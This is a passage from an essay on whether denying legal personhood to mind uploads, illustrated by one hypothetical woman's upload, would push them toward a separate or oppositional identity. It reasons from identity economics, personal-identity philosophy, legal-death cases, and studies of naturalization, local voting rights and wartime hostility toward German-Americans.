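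The uploads' lower status discourages switching. If the uploads had kept their status of 4, Ruth's upload would have switched once the weight on body passed 0.50. With their status at 1, the weight has to pass about 0.69.

On this account, the effect of refusing uploads personhood depends heavily on how it is done. A law that quietly left uploads worse off might make them want even more to count as human. A compulsory register, identity cards marked "artificial" and a long public argument about whether uploads are machines would draw attention to their bodies, and could push them away from identifying as human even if each did them little material harm. A shared danger could have the opposite effect, since Shayo expects a common threat to make people more aware of what they share with the rest of the nation.

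### Identifying with neither

Shayo mentions that the model can include an option to identify with no group, at a fixed psychological penalty. If that penalty were 0.5, identifying with no group would be worth −0.5 in the last row of the table, better than identifying with humanity (−1.12) or with other uploads (−0.92). Ruth's upload would stop thinking of itself as human without starting to think of itself as an upload. Similarly, the Ingrian Finns felt less Finnish but no more Russian.

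Shayo's model is less useful on whether an upload belongs to humanity in the first place. He takes the groups and their members as given, and in his main version people choose only among groups they belong to, but an upload's membership in humanity is in dispute. He also assumes that everyone roughly agrees on how groups rank, whereas an upload might think that humanity had disgraced itself by refusing it, or that a life without ageing was worth more than a vote.

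People can also act on the terms in the formula. They can try to raise their group's status, reduce their distance from it, or change their identity (Abramson and Shayo 2022). The Asian Americans who displayed their knowledge of American culture were in effect reducing their distance from other Americans. An upload cannot do this by changing its body, but it can keep up the life it had, and it would then remain close to other people in everything except running on a computer.

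A refusal could take that life away too, since without legal standing Ruth's upload might lose its clients, its home and most of its daily contact with biological people. If its score for way of life fell from 1 to 0.2, the average for other uploads, and the uploads' status were 1, it would turn away from humanity once the weight on body passed about 0.22, rather than 0.69.

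## Being refused as the same person

Ruth Dunmore's upload could have a bank account, a vote and plenty of biological friends, and still be unable to get a registrar to withdraw Ruth's death certificate. The minorities in the studies discussed so far had faced dislike or doubts that they belonged, but nobody had told them that their childhood memories were somebody else's. The closest human parallel is a living person whom the law counts as dead.

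### What hangs on a death certificate

Most US states define death as the irreversible end of either breathing and circulation or all brain function. A scan that slices up the brain meets both definitions, so a doctor could certify Ruth's death. If technicians began while she was alive, a prosecutor could call it a killing, because consent is generally not a defence to homicide. The firm would have to wait until her illness killed her, or find a state that allowed the scan as a form of assisted dying.

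The certificate then settles many other matters, and the answers change again if the scan spares the original.

| Matter | Upload counts as Ruth | Upload counts as someone new | Ruth survived the scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the house | Upload keeps it | Heirs receive it | Living Ruth keeps it |
| Marriage to Martin | Continues unless one of them divorces | Ended when Ruth died | Continues with the living Ruth |
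| Bank loan | Upload owes it | Estate repays what it can | Living Ruth owes it |
| Life insurance | Insurer pays nothing yet | Insurer pays the heirs | Insurer pays nothing yet |
| Pension for life | Fund pays the upload, perhaps for centuries | Fund stops paying | Fund pays the living Ruth |
| A crime Ruth committed | Upload can stand trial | Nobody can | Living Ruth can stand trial |
| Name and date of birth | Upload keeps both | Upload needs new papers | Two claimants to one set of papers |

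Some institutions would have reasons to deny that an upload is the same person without bearing uploads any ill will. A pension fund, for example, sets its contributions on the assumption that members die, and it could go bankrupt if they didn't. The firm would have mixed interests, since counting the upload as Ruth would help it against a homicide charge but undermine its claim to own her.

A death certificate also becomes harder to undo as other people come to rely on it. If Martin has remarried and the daughter has sold the house, cancelling the certificate would harm his second wife and the buyer, who did nothing wrong.

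### Living people whom the law counts as dead

Donald Miller lost his job in Ohio and disappeared in 1986. He had a wife and two children, and owed thousands of dollars in child support. A court declared him dead in 1994. According to CNN (2013), he told the court that he did not know about the ruling when he returned around 2005. He wanted his driving licence and Social Security number back. His ex-wife Robin had sought the ruling so that the family could collect death benefits, and the Los Angeles Times (2013) reported that she opposed changing it because she might have to repay them.

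In October 2013 Judge Allan Davis refused to change Miller's death ruling, though he observed that Miller appeared to be in good health. Ohio law allows three years for changing a death ruling, and Miller had missed the deadline. "You're still deceased as far as the law is concerned," Davis told him, as quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Ohio judge tells man he's still legally dead* (2013).

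Lal Bihari, a farmer in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, learned that official records listed him as dead when he went to a revenue office for proof of identity for a loan application. His uncle had bribed an official to register the death to get Bihari's ancestral land. Bihari spent 19 years fighting the entry and won in 1994. During that time he stood for election to show that he was alive, and added *Mritak*, Hindi for "deceased", to his name.

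He also founded the Uttar Pradesh Association of Dead People. Land is scarce in the state's crowded districts, and other families had also paid officials to record living relatives as dead. The association campaigns to reverse false entries and stop new ones, so their shared refusal did give members an organisation, a name and a cause. But they wanted their own names and land, not a life as a separate people. In this they resemble the young Dominicans of Haitian descent, who organised around the nationality that a court had denied them. The association's name also mocks the state, and a member who wins his case is no longer officially dead.

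Miller started nothing like that. According to International Business Times' *Judge Rules Living Ohio Man, Donald Miller, Must Remain Legally Dead*, he accepted the ruling without much fuss. He had few others in his position to organise, and his disappearance had led to the ruling, so he had less reason to think it unjust. This fits the finding that people with piercings rallied to their group less when widespread discrimination seemed deserved. But two cases from such different places can't show that legitimacy explains the different responses.

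In both cases a relative gained from the legal death. Ruth's upload would probably face the same problem, since Martin and the daughter have the most to lose if it counted as Ruth. It might come to resent them long before it resented biological humans in general.

Uploads would have more trouble than Miller or Bihari in proving who they are. Nobody in the Ohio courtroom doubted that Miller was Miller. Officials in Uttar Pradesh would agree in principle that a living man should not be listed as dead, and Bihari had to establish a fact that everyone knew how to check. Ruth's upload could answer every question about her life correctly and still lose, because the registrar might think a perfect copy of a dead woman would do the same. An association of uploads could therefore fail for decades where the Indian one wins cases, and it may eventually start building new lives for its members if it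 cannot get their old ones back.

### Whether the upload is Ruth

Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time. On the psychological view, a person continues for as long as their memories, character and intentions do. In John Locke's standard example, a prince's consciousness enters a cobbler's body, and Locke concludes that the resulting person is the prince. If an accurate emulation carries on Ruth's psychology in the right way, the upload is Ruth. On the biological view, Ruth was a living human organism, so she died when the organism did, and the upload is a replica that seems to remember a life it never lived.

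Copying is a problem for the psychological view. Suppose the firm starts two uploads, A and B, and both count as Ruth. Then A and B are the same person, yet A can catch a virus while B is fine. Derek Parfit described a similar case in which a scanner records him on Earth without harming him and a machine on Mars builds his replica. He can talk to the replica, and it feels nothing when he pinches himself, so he concluded that they are two people. But he also argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection through the right kind of cause, rather than identity, and one person can have that connection with two successors. On his view, neither A nor B is Ruth, but she has not simply died.

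Robert Nozick proposed a different rule in 1981. *Putting your money where your self is* (Woike, Collard and Hood, 2020) lays it out as a series of decisions. A later person is the same as an earlier one only if they are close enough to the earlier one and closer than any other candidate. If two candidates tie for closest, the most plausible verdict is that the original no longer exists. Closeness is a weighted sum of several factors.

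Suppose Ruth gives memory a weight of 0.4, personality 0.3, body 0.2 and friends 0.1, and requires a total of at least 0.6 to count someone as the same person. An upload that keeps her memory and personality but loses her body and friends scores 0.7, so it meets her standard.

- If the scan destroyed her brain, the upload has no rival and passes 0.6, so it is Ruth.
- If the scan spared her, the living Ruth scores 1.0 and the upload is someone else.
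- If the firm starts two uploads after her death, they tie at 0.7 and neither is Ruth.

The same upload could therefore be Ruth or a stranger depending on whether the original Ruth survived. Many people find that odd, and it is the usual complaint about Nozick's rule. But the rule probably matches how courts would behave, since a judge is unlikely to give the house to an upload while the original Ruth is alive.

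Nozick held that the correct weights vary from person to person, because each person's own weighting helps determine who they are. If Martin gives the body 0.5, memory and personality 0.2 each, and friends 0.1, he will score the upload at 0.4 and conclude that his wife is dead. But on Nozick's account, whether Ruth could survive a scan would depend partly on her own weights, not Martin's.

Bamford and Danaher's *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human (‘Mind Uploading’)* (2017) approaches the question through the social construction of identity. If being Ruth depends partly on other people treating someone as Ruth, Martin's refusal is more than a factual mistake, because it removes part of what would have made the upload Ruth.

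### What philosophers and other people believe

Most philosophers who answered a survey question about uploading, described as "brain replaced by digital emulation", thought that the original would die. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports the 2020 survey, which 1,785 of the 7,685 invited academic philosophers completed, though not all of them answered this question.

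| Question | Survival | Death | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind uploading | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |
| Teletransporter that rebuilds the traveller from new matter | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |

The percentages include people who only leaned towards an answer. Fewer philosophers chose survival than their general theories would suggest, given that 43.7% favoured the psychological view of identity and only 19.1% the biological one. Doubts about machine minds may account for part of the gap. Only 39.2% accepted that some future AI systems would be conscious, and a philosopher who thinks identity follows the mind will still expect Ruth to die if they think the computer has no mind.

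Other people seem more willing to see uploading as survival. *Study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes researchers who found that participants who read about a scientist uploading himself did not regard this as death or suicide, although he lost his body. Participants who were more anxious about death approved of uploading more.

Ordinary people also worry less about branching. In *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, Weaver and Turri told 50 Americans a story about Derek, who uses a teletransporter to visit his wife on Venus and his mother on Mars at the same moment. Each woman hugs the man who steps out, and his house on Earth is empty. 70% chose the answer that Derek hugged both women, and 56% later selected both Venus and Mars as his location. When the story was about two bodies that each received half of his brain,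 73% said that he hugged both. So if two copies of Ruth each claimed to be her, many people might accept both claims, though there would still be only one half-share of the house.

Woike and colleagues asked which features people use to decide who counts as the same person. In two studies, they told 1,525 participants that a travel accident would split them into two people. For example, one successor might get the participant's memories and friends, and the other their body, personality and possessions. In the second study, participants had to leave an indivisible estate to one successor. The odds of choosing a successor were 9.5 times higher if that person had the participant's memories, 3.7 times higher for personality, and about 1.5 times higher for the body or for friends. Possessions made no significant difference. These results favour an upload, which would have the memories and the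 personality. However, each successor in the story had a living human body, and participants never had to live with one.

People gave less weight to memories when deciding who should bear a penalty. Protzko, Tobia and colleagues (2023), in *Do Obligations Follow the Mind or Body?*, described two crash victims whose surgeons swap their brains. One had earlier received a fine and a prison sentence. The researchers asked 1,500 American adults who should now pay the fine, serve the sentence, drive the car and sleep with the spouse. The table shows the percentages who assigned each entirely to one of the two people.

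| | Person with the old mind | Person with the old body |
|---|---|---|
| Pays the fine | 35% | 26% |
| Goes to prison | 41% | 11% |
| Drives the car | 25% | 13% |
| Sleeps with the spouse | 26% | 21% |

The other participants divided things up or gave them to neither. People were more willing to assign the old mind its punishments than its car or its marriage. If that pattern held for uploads, people might treat Ruth's upload as Ruth when collecting her debts but not when it claimed her house. The upload could hardly think that fair, whether or not it really was Ruth.

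Protzko and colleagues also tested 576 lawyers, accountants and bank managers who deal with estates, taxes and similar obligations. Of these, 40% said the man with the swapped brain was wherever his body was, compared with 32% of the public. They were also more likely to make the body pay the fine and fulfil a work contract. The researchers suggest that professionals prefer a criterion they can check from outside. An upload would have to deal with these professions without an old body to show them.

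### Rejected or new

How Ruth's upload reacts to the certificate depends on whom it thinks it is.

If the upload believes it is Ruth, the certificate is an unusually complete rejection, because it takes away the upload's past along with its house. The upload would have a reason to find others in the same position, but their common aim would be to get back to their separate lives, as it was in Uttar Pradesh. Ruth would want to be Martin's wife again, and the Norwegian judge would want his seat on the bench back. They might be allies for years without feeling that they were one people.

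Ruth could also have paid for the scan without expecting to survive it. Perhaps she agreed with most of the philosophers and thought of the upload as a kind of child who would know all her stories. Her upload would remember thinking so. It might choose a new name, mourn Ruth, and feel drawn to other uploads because only they know what it is like to start life with someone else's memories. It would then have a separate identity that rejection had not caused, and the certificate would match its own view of itself. This upload would not welcome recognition as Ruth, which would make it liable for her loan and married to a man it had never met, though it would still object to being property.

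So strong attachment among uploads would not by itself prove that refusal had caused it.

People who expect to die in the scan are less likely to buy one, so most early uploads would probably think they were the same people as their originals. Suppose 1,000 people divide as the philosophers did, with about 275 expecting to survive, 542 expecting to die and 184 giving some other answer. If 20% of the first group, 2% of the second and 5% of the third upload (these rates are invented), there would be 55, 11 and 9 uploads, and 73% of them would have expected to survive. Most uploads would then feel injured if they were refused recognition as the same people, even in a society where most people sincerely believed that the originals were dead.

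An upload's belief that it is the same person could also change after the scan. After ten years of hearing that Ruth is dead, her upload might stop claiming to be her, which could come as a relief. But it might also reason that if it isn't Ruth, it never made her promises, since Ruth was the one who married Martin and paid taxes for forty years. A state that insists uploads are new people gives them an argument for treating their originals' loyalties as somebody else's, although they would still have the feelings behind those loyalties.

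If the original Ruth is alive, she may be the one who refuses to accept the upload as the same person. In 1560 a French court hanged Arnaud du Tilh, who had lived for three years as Martin Guerre, with Guerre's wife and property, until the real Guerre came home from war. Woike and colleagues tell the story to show how much can depend on identity. Unlike du Tilh, who was lying, the upload would sincerely remember the wedding. But it would also know that it would refuse too in the living Ruth's place, since it has the same character and would have the same house to protect, so it would find it hard to see her refusal as prejudice. It might settle for the status of an adult descendant, one of the arrangements Muzyka suggested.

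### Keeping old groups

Psychologists including Catherine Haslam and Jolanda Jetten have studied how life changes such as illness or retirement affect people's group memberships. In their social identity model of identity change, much of the harm from such changes comes from losing groups that were part of who people were. People cope better if they belonged to several groups beforehand, keep some of them, and can join new ones that are compatible with the old.

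In a study of 53 people recovering from strokes, those who had belonged to more groups and kept more of them were more satisfied with their lives. In another study, English retirees who had belonged to two groups before retiring had an estimated 2% risk of dying within six years if they kept both, and 12% if they lost both. The researchers adjusted for earlier health, but membership may not explain all of that difference, because declining health can both make people leave groups and shorten their lives.

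A stroke patient who leaves a choir is still the person who used to sing in it. But if Ruth's upload were not recognised as Ruth, it would lose all her memberships at once, because it would be treated as never having had them. Her marriage and her surveyor's licence would lapse with her death, and her places in the party and the choir might too. The only group certain to admit the upload would then be other uploads, whatever it believed about being Ruth.

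Much of this is outside the registrar's control, however. A choir, a party branch or a circle of old friends can include the upload under Ruth's name without deciding whether it is Ruth. On this model, an upload that kept such memberships could also join an association of uploads without conflict. If the choir turned the upload away, saying that Ruth was dead, the association would have to take the choir's place.

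## What happened when states refused or granted membership

Most of the studies so far relied on people's own reports of how rejected they felt, and someone who already disliked the majority may have noticed more slights. Official decisions are easier to verify, and researchers who know whom a state accepted and whom it refused can compare how the two groups lived afterwards.

### Swiss towns that voted on their neighbours

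Until 2003 some Swiss municipalities decided citizenship applications by secret ballot. Voters received a leaflet with a résumé of each applicant, and anyone who won a majority of yes votes became Swiss. For *Naturalization fosters the long-term political integration of immigrants*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Pietrantuono (2015) searched the archives of all 46 municipalities that did this, then traced the applicants and interviewed 768 of them by telephone between 2011 and 2014. Those who had become Swiss had been citizens for 13 years on average.

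The researchers compared only accepted and refused applicants who had won between 35% and 65% of the vote. Voters may have turned down people who were already struggling to fit in, so comparing all applicants would be misleading. The researchers made the comparison in two ways. The first matched applicants on the details in their leaflets, assuming voters had little else to go on. That is a strong assumption in a small town, where some voters would have known the applicant from work or from their children's school.

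The second way avoids the problem by comparing applicants who fell just above and just below the 50% line. Suppose one applicant, Emine, gets 1,010 votes for and 1,000 against, while another, Dragan, gets 1,000 for and 1,010 against. Rain on polling day could have reversed the two results. If many applicants who narrowly won live differently years later from many who narrowly lost, the decision itself is the likely cause. The researchers checked that applicants on either side of the line were alike in education, age, sex, origin and years in Switzerland. They also checked that vote shares did not bunch just above 50%, as they would if applicants could push their own results over the line.

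Refused applicants could apply again, and about seven in ten of those who had narrowly lost later became Swiss. Winning just over 50% of the vote therefore raised the chance of holding a Swiss passport by only about 28 percentage points. It raised the average score on an index of political integration by 0.15. If the whole rise came from the 28% for whom the first vote was decisive, their scores rose by an average of 0.15 ÷ 0.28, or a little over 0.5, which is about one standard deviation of the index. The researchers' formal estimate, which fits a straight line on each side of 50%, was 0.83.

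| Outcome | Average without citizenship | Effect of citizenship, matching on leaflets | Effect of citizenship, at the 50% line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voted in the last federal election | 0% (not eligible) | +58 points | +64 points |
| Believes people like them can influence the government (0 to 1) | 0.44 | +0.25 | +0.39 |
| Political knowledge (0 to 1) | 0.27 | +0.28 | +0.52 |
| Took part in informal politics in the past year | 8% | +12 points (not significant) | +17 points (not significant) |
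| Combined index | 0 across the whole sample | +0.61 | +0.83 |

Some of these results are true almost by definition. Foreigners cannot vote in federal elections, so the first row shows only how many new citizens voted, and they did so about as often as people who had been Swiss from birth (52%). Refused applicants are also largely correct if they think that people like them have no influence on the government. Political knowledge is a better test, because anyone can learn the president's name, and people without citizenship knew about half as much as those who had gained it.

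The fourth row matters most for the question of opposition. It covers informal politics, such as demonstrations, petitions, boycotts and approaches to politicians, nearly all of which are open to foreigners. If refusal had made people angry enough to organise, their anger should have shown up there. But only 8% of those without citizenship had done any of these things in a year, and people who had gained citizenship, if anything, did them more often.

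In 2017 the same three researchers published a companion study that measured social integration by whether people planned to stay in Switzerland, joined clubs, read Swiss newspapers and thought they belonged to a group that faced discrimination. Citizenship raised the combined score by about one standard deviation, although its effect on club membership was uncertain. It also made people 28 percentage points less likely to say that their group faced discrimination. New citizens either met less discrimination or no longer counted themselves as members of the group that faced it.

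The social integration score rose by 0.52 among immigrants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia, who face the most hostility in Switzerland, but by only 0.06 among the rest. It rose by 0.59 among people born abroad and 0.09 among those born in Switzerland to foreign parents. The Swiss-born applicants are the better comparison for Ruth Dunmore's upload, which would remember a whole life in the country that refused it. Refusal seems to have done them little social harm, perhaps because they already had friends, jobs and the language, which a vote could not take away. In the 2015 study, though, they gained as much politically as applicants born abroad did.

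### Whether the refused became bitter

A gap between accepted and refused applicants could open because citizenship draws people in, or because refusal pushes them further out than if they had never applied. Only the second explanation would support the worry about uploads. Hainmueller and colleagues reasoned that people embittered by refusal would distrust the neighbours who voted no, the local authorities that ran the vote or the courts that let it stand. They asked about all three and found that the refused were no more distrustful than the accepted, with estimated differences close to zero.

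So people who were refused membership were more likely to think that their group faced discrimination, but no more likely to distrust the people and institutions that had refused them. This supports the idea that refusal makes people see their group as discriminated against, an early step towards hostility, but casts doubt on the later step of distrust.

Comparing close winners with close losers would miss any bitterness that a public vote on one's fitness to belong causes equally in both groups, since even a narrow winner knows that nearly half the voters rejected her. The interviews also took place many years after most of the votes, and resentment may have faded by then. The angriest applicants might have left the country, though narrowly accepted and narrowly refused applicants were about equally likely to appear in the survey. The interviewers did not ask whether refused applicants felt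 any bond with one another.

The Swiss refusal was mild compared with Tennessee's statute. Rejected applicants kept their permanent residence permits, wages, bank accounts and right to sue. They could also reapply, and most did so successfully. The closest equivalent for uploads would be a state that treated Ruth's upload as a legal person but withheld the vote until its neighbours approved. The Swiss results suggest that such an upload would be less interested in politics and more inclined to think that people treated uploads badly, but would trust its neighbours about as much as an upload they had approved. They don't show how it would react to becoming the firm's property.

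### Voting before citizenship

Some states let foreigners vote in local elections without making them citizens, and a legislature might offer uploads a similarly limited franchise. In Norway, foreigners qualify after three years of residence. Someone who arrived three years and a week before polling day can vote, while someone who arrived two weeks later has to wait for the next local election. Few people plan a move around a foreign council election, so chance largely decides who gets the vote early.

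Ferwerda, Finseraas and Bergh (2018), in *Voting Rights and Immigrant Incorporation*, used this accident of timing and found that immigrants who gained the right to vote earlier were more likely to vote in later elections. The effect was strongest among people from dictatorships and weak democracies, and there were signs that it spread to other kinds of political engagement. The sample came from 27 municipalities, including Oslo and Bergen, where immigrants earned more and were much more likely to have a job than immigrants elsewhere in Norway.

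Sweden has had a similar rule since 1976, also with a three-year threshold. Engdahl, Lindgren and Rosenqvist (2018), in *The role of local voting rights for foreign citizens*, compared immigrants from outside the EU who arrived just before and just after the cut-off. Sweden has held elections every four years since 1998, so someone who narrowly misses the cut-off for one election waits nearly seven years after arriving to vote. The published version, *The Role of Local Voting Rights for Non-Naturalized Immigrants*, reports little compelling evidence that a shorter wait helped people integrate politically.

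Two neighbouring countries with almost the same rule therefore had different results. The Norwegian effect was concentrated among immigrants from undemocratic countries, so the effect of early voting rights could depend on who moves to each country and when. People who have never voted in a free election may learn the habit if they can vote soon after arriving, whereas others already have it when they arrive. Ruth voted for forty years before her scan, so on this reading her upload would be like the immigrants who gained least from an early vote. The effect may also differ in size where immigrants are poorer than in Norway.

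In both studies, people had to wait to vote, but everyone who stayed long enough could. The studies are therefore a fair guide to the three-to-five-year wait a state might impose on new copies of an upload, and their results give little reason to fear that such a wait would turn uploads against anyone. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of a ban with no end date.

The right to vote locally might also satisfy people who would otherwise have sought full membership. *Voting Rights for Foreigners Impact the Naturalisation Rate*, published by the German economic research institute ZEW, describes a study in which the effect depended on where immigrants came from. Those from poorer countries were more likely to become citizens if they could already vote locally, while those from developed countries were about ten percentage points less likely to do so over four years. Among people from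 countries in between, the two effects may have cancelled out.

The local vote may have been enough for people from rich countries because they had less need of the new passport. If the same held for uploads, a few reserved seats might satisfy wealthy uploads with sympathetic families, while those whose standing was precarious would treat the seats as a first step. That could split a movement for full rights, and some legislators might welcome the split.

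A limited vote may also make its holders look apathetic. In *Granting Immigrants the Right to Vote in National Elections*, Aggeborn, Andersson and colleagues (2023) estimated from Swedish administrative data that letting non-citizens vote nationally could raise their turnout by 10 to 20 percentage points. A non-citizen who skips a council election may care more about the national one held on the same day, in which she can't vote. If turnout on a separate roll for uploads were low, opponents might conclude that uploads didn't value voting, even if many were uninterested only in the elections open to them.

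### Hostile neighbours

Before the First World War, Americans thought well of German immigrants, then the country's largest immigrant group. In 1908, a panel of professionals who rated immigrant nationalities placed Germans above the English. Opinion began to turn in 1915, after a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, and became openly hostile after the United States entered the war in 1917. Crowds made Germans kiss the flag, a network of 250,000 volunteers watched for disloyalty, and the government interned thousands of people who had not become citizens. In 1918, a mob in Collinsville, Illinois, lynched a German named Robert Prager.

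Fouka (2019), in *How Do Immigrants Respond to Discrimination?*, asked whether discrimination makes a minority withdraw into itself or try harder to fit in. She pointed out that many measures of integration depend on natives as well as immigrants. A fall in intermarriage, for example, could mean that either group has become less willing. She therefore used choices that immigrants control themselves, such as the names they give their children and whether they apply for citizenship. Applying was a serious commitment for Germans, who had to renounce their German citizenship.

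To judge how German a first name was, she used an index based on how common the name was among the sons of immigrants from each country. Indexes of this kind work roughly as follows:

index = 100 × share of Germans with the name ÷ (share of Germans with the name + share of others with the name)

If 6 in every 1,000 boys with German fathers were called Otto and 2 in every 1,000 other boys were (invented figures), Otto would score 100 × 6 ÷ (6 + 2) = 75. A name equally common in both groups scores 50, and one that Germans never use scores 0.

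Fouka used a difference-in-differences method to compare how the choices of Germans and other nationalities changed during the war. Germans began to give their children less German names. Among 16 ethnic groups ranked from the least distinctive names to the most, they moved from ninth before the war to second after it. Their petitions for citizenship more than doubled from the pre-war average, and petitioners became more likely to Americanise their own first names. The same parents gave their later children less German names than their earlier ones, so the change can't be explained by the least assimilated families going home.

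Names changed more in states with more hostility. Fouka measured hostility by the number of anti-German incidents reported in the press and, separately, by how far the Democratic vote had risen in 1916, when Woodrow Wilson ran for re-election while denouncing "hyphenated Americans".

People can change their names without changing how they see themselves. George Washington Ochs, a Philadelphian whose parents were German, asked a court to let him become George Oakes so that his sons would not carry a "Teutonic appellation" that might arouse hostility. He might have felt as German as ever. Fouka's results show what people did in public when being recognised as German was dangerous. Ruth's upload might likewise present itself as biological on the telephone while privately identifying as an upload more strongly than before.

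### A banned language

Fouka's *Backlash* (2016) found the opposite response to a different measure from the same period. German-language teaching was common before the war in church schools and in bilingual public schools in cities such as Cincinnati and Indianapolis. Between 1917 and 1923, 23 states restricted foreign languages in elementary schools. Ohio and Indiana passed laws aimed specifically at German, while neighbouring Michigan and Kentucky had no such laws.

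Fouka followed children from the border areas of these four states through later censuses and army records. She compared those young enough to be at school under the ban with slightly older people from the same state, then compared that gap with the gap between the same age groups across the border. Children of German immigrants who grew up under the ban were 6 to 9 percentage points more likely to marry someone of German origin and 7 to 9 points less likely to volunteer for the US Army in the Second World War. They also gave their own children more German names, an effect Fouka likens in size to the difference between calling a son Ted and calling him Adelbert.

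The ban's effect was weaker or reversed among people with one German parent. Overall, it had no clear effect on assimilation, but it widened the gap between people with two German parents and people with one. The law therefore pushed part of the minority away from the majority and may have drawn another part closer.

The backlash was also stronger in counties with fewer Germans and in counties with more Lutherans, whose churches had strongly emphasized schooling in German. Fouka argues that parents who wanted their children to grow up German made up at home for what the school no longer taught. Parents had to work harder at this where their children had few other Germans to play with. Lost schooling cannot explain the result, since affected children, if anything, stayed in school longer.

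Only two states passed the laws she studied, so anything else that affected German children in Ohio and Indiana around 1919, but not in Kentucky or Michigan, could explain some of the difference. The links with family and county make that less likely, because another explanation would have to account for them too.

### Why one group did both

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The 2019 study compares Germans with other immigrants, while the 2016 study compares Germans affected by the ban with other Germans. Wartime hostility could have led all German families to choose much more American names, and the ban could then have partly reversed that change for some of them. Someone in Ohio might have picked a more German name than his cousin in Michigan did, but a less German one than their grandfather would have chosen.

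The studies also covered people at different stages of life. The parents who avoided German names in 1918 were adults reacting to a danger they could see. The people whom the ban influenced to choose German names were children when it took effect, and they named their own children a decade or more later, after the mobs had gone.

It probably also mattered whether giving way brought any benefit. A family that took an English name could expect fewer insults and perhaps a better job. A family whose school dropped German got little in return. The state had made the choice for them, and they could still undo part of it at home. Fouka's other evidence fits this, because the children who reacted against the ban were those whose parents were most attached to German culture. The distinction between private hostility and official action is less likely to explain the difference on its own, since Germans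 met both during the war, and Fouka acknowledges that internment and bans on the German press may have contributed to the change in names and petitions.

In some places, uploads could not respond in the first way. Germans who wanted to prove their loyalty could file a petition for a court to consider, but Tennessee's statute gives Ruth's upload nothing to file. If those refused membership have no way to satisfy the people refusing them, the wartime result offers little reassurance.

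The school ban carries over less directly, because its effect depended on parents who already had a culture to hand down, and the first uploads would have no older generation of uploads to learn from. Ruth's upload would, however, have Ruth's past from the start. The nearest equivalent to forbidding German might therefore be a law that forbade an upload to use its original's name or to describe itself as married. By analogy, the upload would then hold on more strongly to being Ruth, especially in private. It would resist the state, but it would still want Ruth's old place among biological people.

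After forty years, a later generation of uploads could have its own slang, holidays and ways of raising copies. A state that tried to suppress those customs would be much closer to Ohio in 1919.

### Whether fairer laws soften discrimination

A state's attitude toward people may affect how much it hurts them to be refused by someone else, such as a bank clerk. Hilgenstock and May (2026), in *How integration policies relate to perceptions of discrimination and feelings of belonging*, tested this on 18,286 immigrants and children of immigrants in 20 European countries, surveyed between 2016 and 2024. Respondents rated their emotional attachment to the country from 0 to 10 and said whether they belonged to a group that faced discrimination there. The researchers compared countries' policies using a published index of how far each country's laws help immigrants in areas such as family reunion,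 access to jobs, political participation and citizenship.

About 12% said their group faced discrimination. Average attachment was 7.4, close to the natives' 7.9, and differences between countries accounted for only 3% of the variation in attachment. People who perceived discrimination felt less attached, but how much less depended on the country's laws. The table shows the change in attachment, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in perceived discrimination.

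| Country's laws on integrating immigrants | Change in attachment |
|---|---|
| Unfavourable | −0.057 |
| Halfway favourable | −0.013 |
| Slightly favourable | −0.004 |
| Favourable | −0.028 (not reliably different from the first row) |

Hilgenstock and May suggest that generous laws change whom people blame. If the state treats immigrants as members, they can blame a rude official alone, but if it does not, he seems to speak for the country. In a state that recognised uploads, a clerk who refused Ruth's upload an account would be breaking the rules, and the upload could complain to his manager. In Tennessee the clerk would be following the rules, and the manager would have to uphold the refusal. The explanation is plausible, but the survey did not ask people whom they blamed.

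All the effects in the table are small. The "unfavourable" and "slightly favourable" categories each contained fewer than two countries. Latvia had the lowest policy score of the twenty countries, so the first row may describe little more than Latvia, where respondents were also the most likely to say that their group faced discrimination. If so, anything peculiar to Latvia would look like an effect of unfavourable laws. The laws hardly changed over the period, so the study compares different countries rather than the same country before and after a reform.

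Favourable laws weakened the link between discrimination and lower attachment only among children of immigrants. Immigrants themselves felt somewhat more attached to countries with favourable laws, but discrimination still went with lower attachment wherever they lived. The researchers think that people who grew up in a country take its laws as a sign of whether it accepts them, while newcomers need the laws for practical things such as a work permit. Unfavourable laws might hurt Ruth's upload in both ways, because it would have a native's sense of what it was owed and a newcomer's need for papers.

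### Integration and hostility

Researchers measure integration by voting, names, marriages and feelings of attachment, and a low score can have several causes. Fouka describes a study by Gould and Klor of Muslims in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Where hate crimes had increased, Muslims later married outside their group less often, fewer Muslim women had jobs, and Muslims spoke poorer English. We can't tell from these figures whether Muslims or the people around them had pulled away.

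Two of the outcomes come closer to measuring hostility. In Switzerland, refusal did not increase distrust. People who had grown up under the ban on German volunteered at a lower rate. But volunteering to fight against one's parents' country is a demanding test of loyalty, and a man who waited for the draft may have wished the United States no harm. Survey experiments on political exclusion measure attitudes directly, so they can detect hostility better than records of names and votes.

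## From a separate identity to an oppositional one

Ruth Dunmore's upload could sing in a choir of uploads, celebrate the day the firm first started it and do most of its business with other uploads, all without wishing biological people any harm. Many human minorities live like this. Swedish speakers in Finland have their own schools, newspapers and political party, and get on well enough with Finnish speakers.

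Hostility and the refusal of norms make an identity oppositional, but one can also occur without the other. A campaigner who sues the government may loathe it, but she still relies on its courts. A boy who skips school with his friends refuses a norm without necessarily holding a grudge. Attachment to a minority doesn't explain hostility or the refusal of norms very well, and in the 1999 questionnaire attachment rose much less with perceived prejudice than hostility did.

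### Refusing the majority's norms

The anthropologist John Ogbu gave the best-known account of how minorities come to reject the majority's norms. He distinguished minorities who had moved to a country by choice from those it had enslaved, conquered or colonised. He thought immigrants treat the majority's customs as useful skills, partly because they can compare their lives with harder ones back home. The descendants of enslaved or conquered people, in his account, have no such comparison, and generations of exclusion have taught them that following the rules brings little reward. They come to define themselves by contrast with the majority, so good marks and standard English can seem like a betrayal of their own group. In 1986 Ogbu and Signithia Fordham described Black students at a Washington high school who held back in their schoolwork for fear that classmates would accuse them of "acting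 white".

Ruth's upload would be closer to Ogbu's immigrants, because Ruth chose the scan and her upload can compare its life with being dead. A copy that the firm started without asking anyone is closer to his involuntary minorities.

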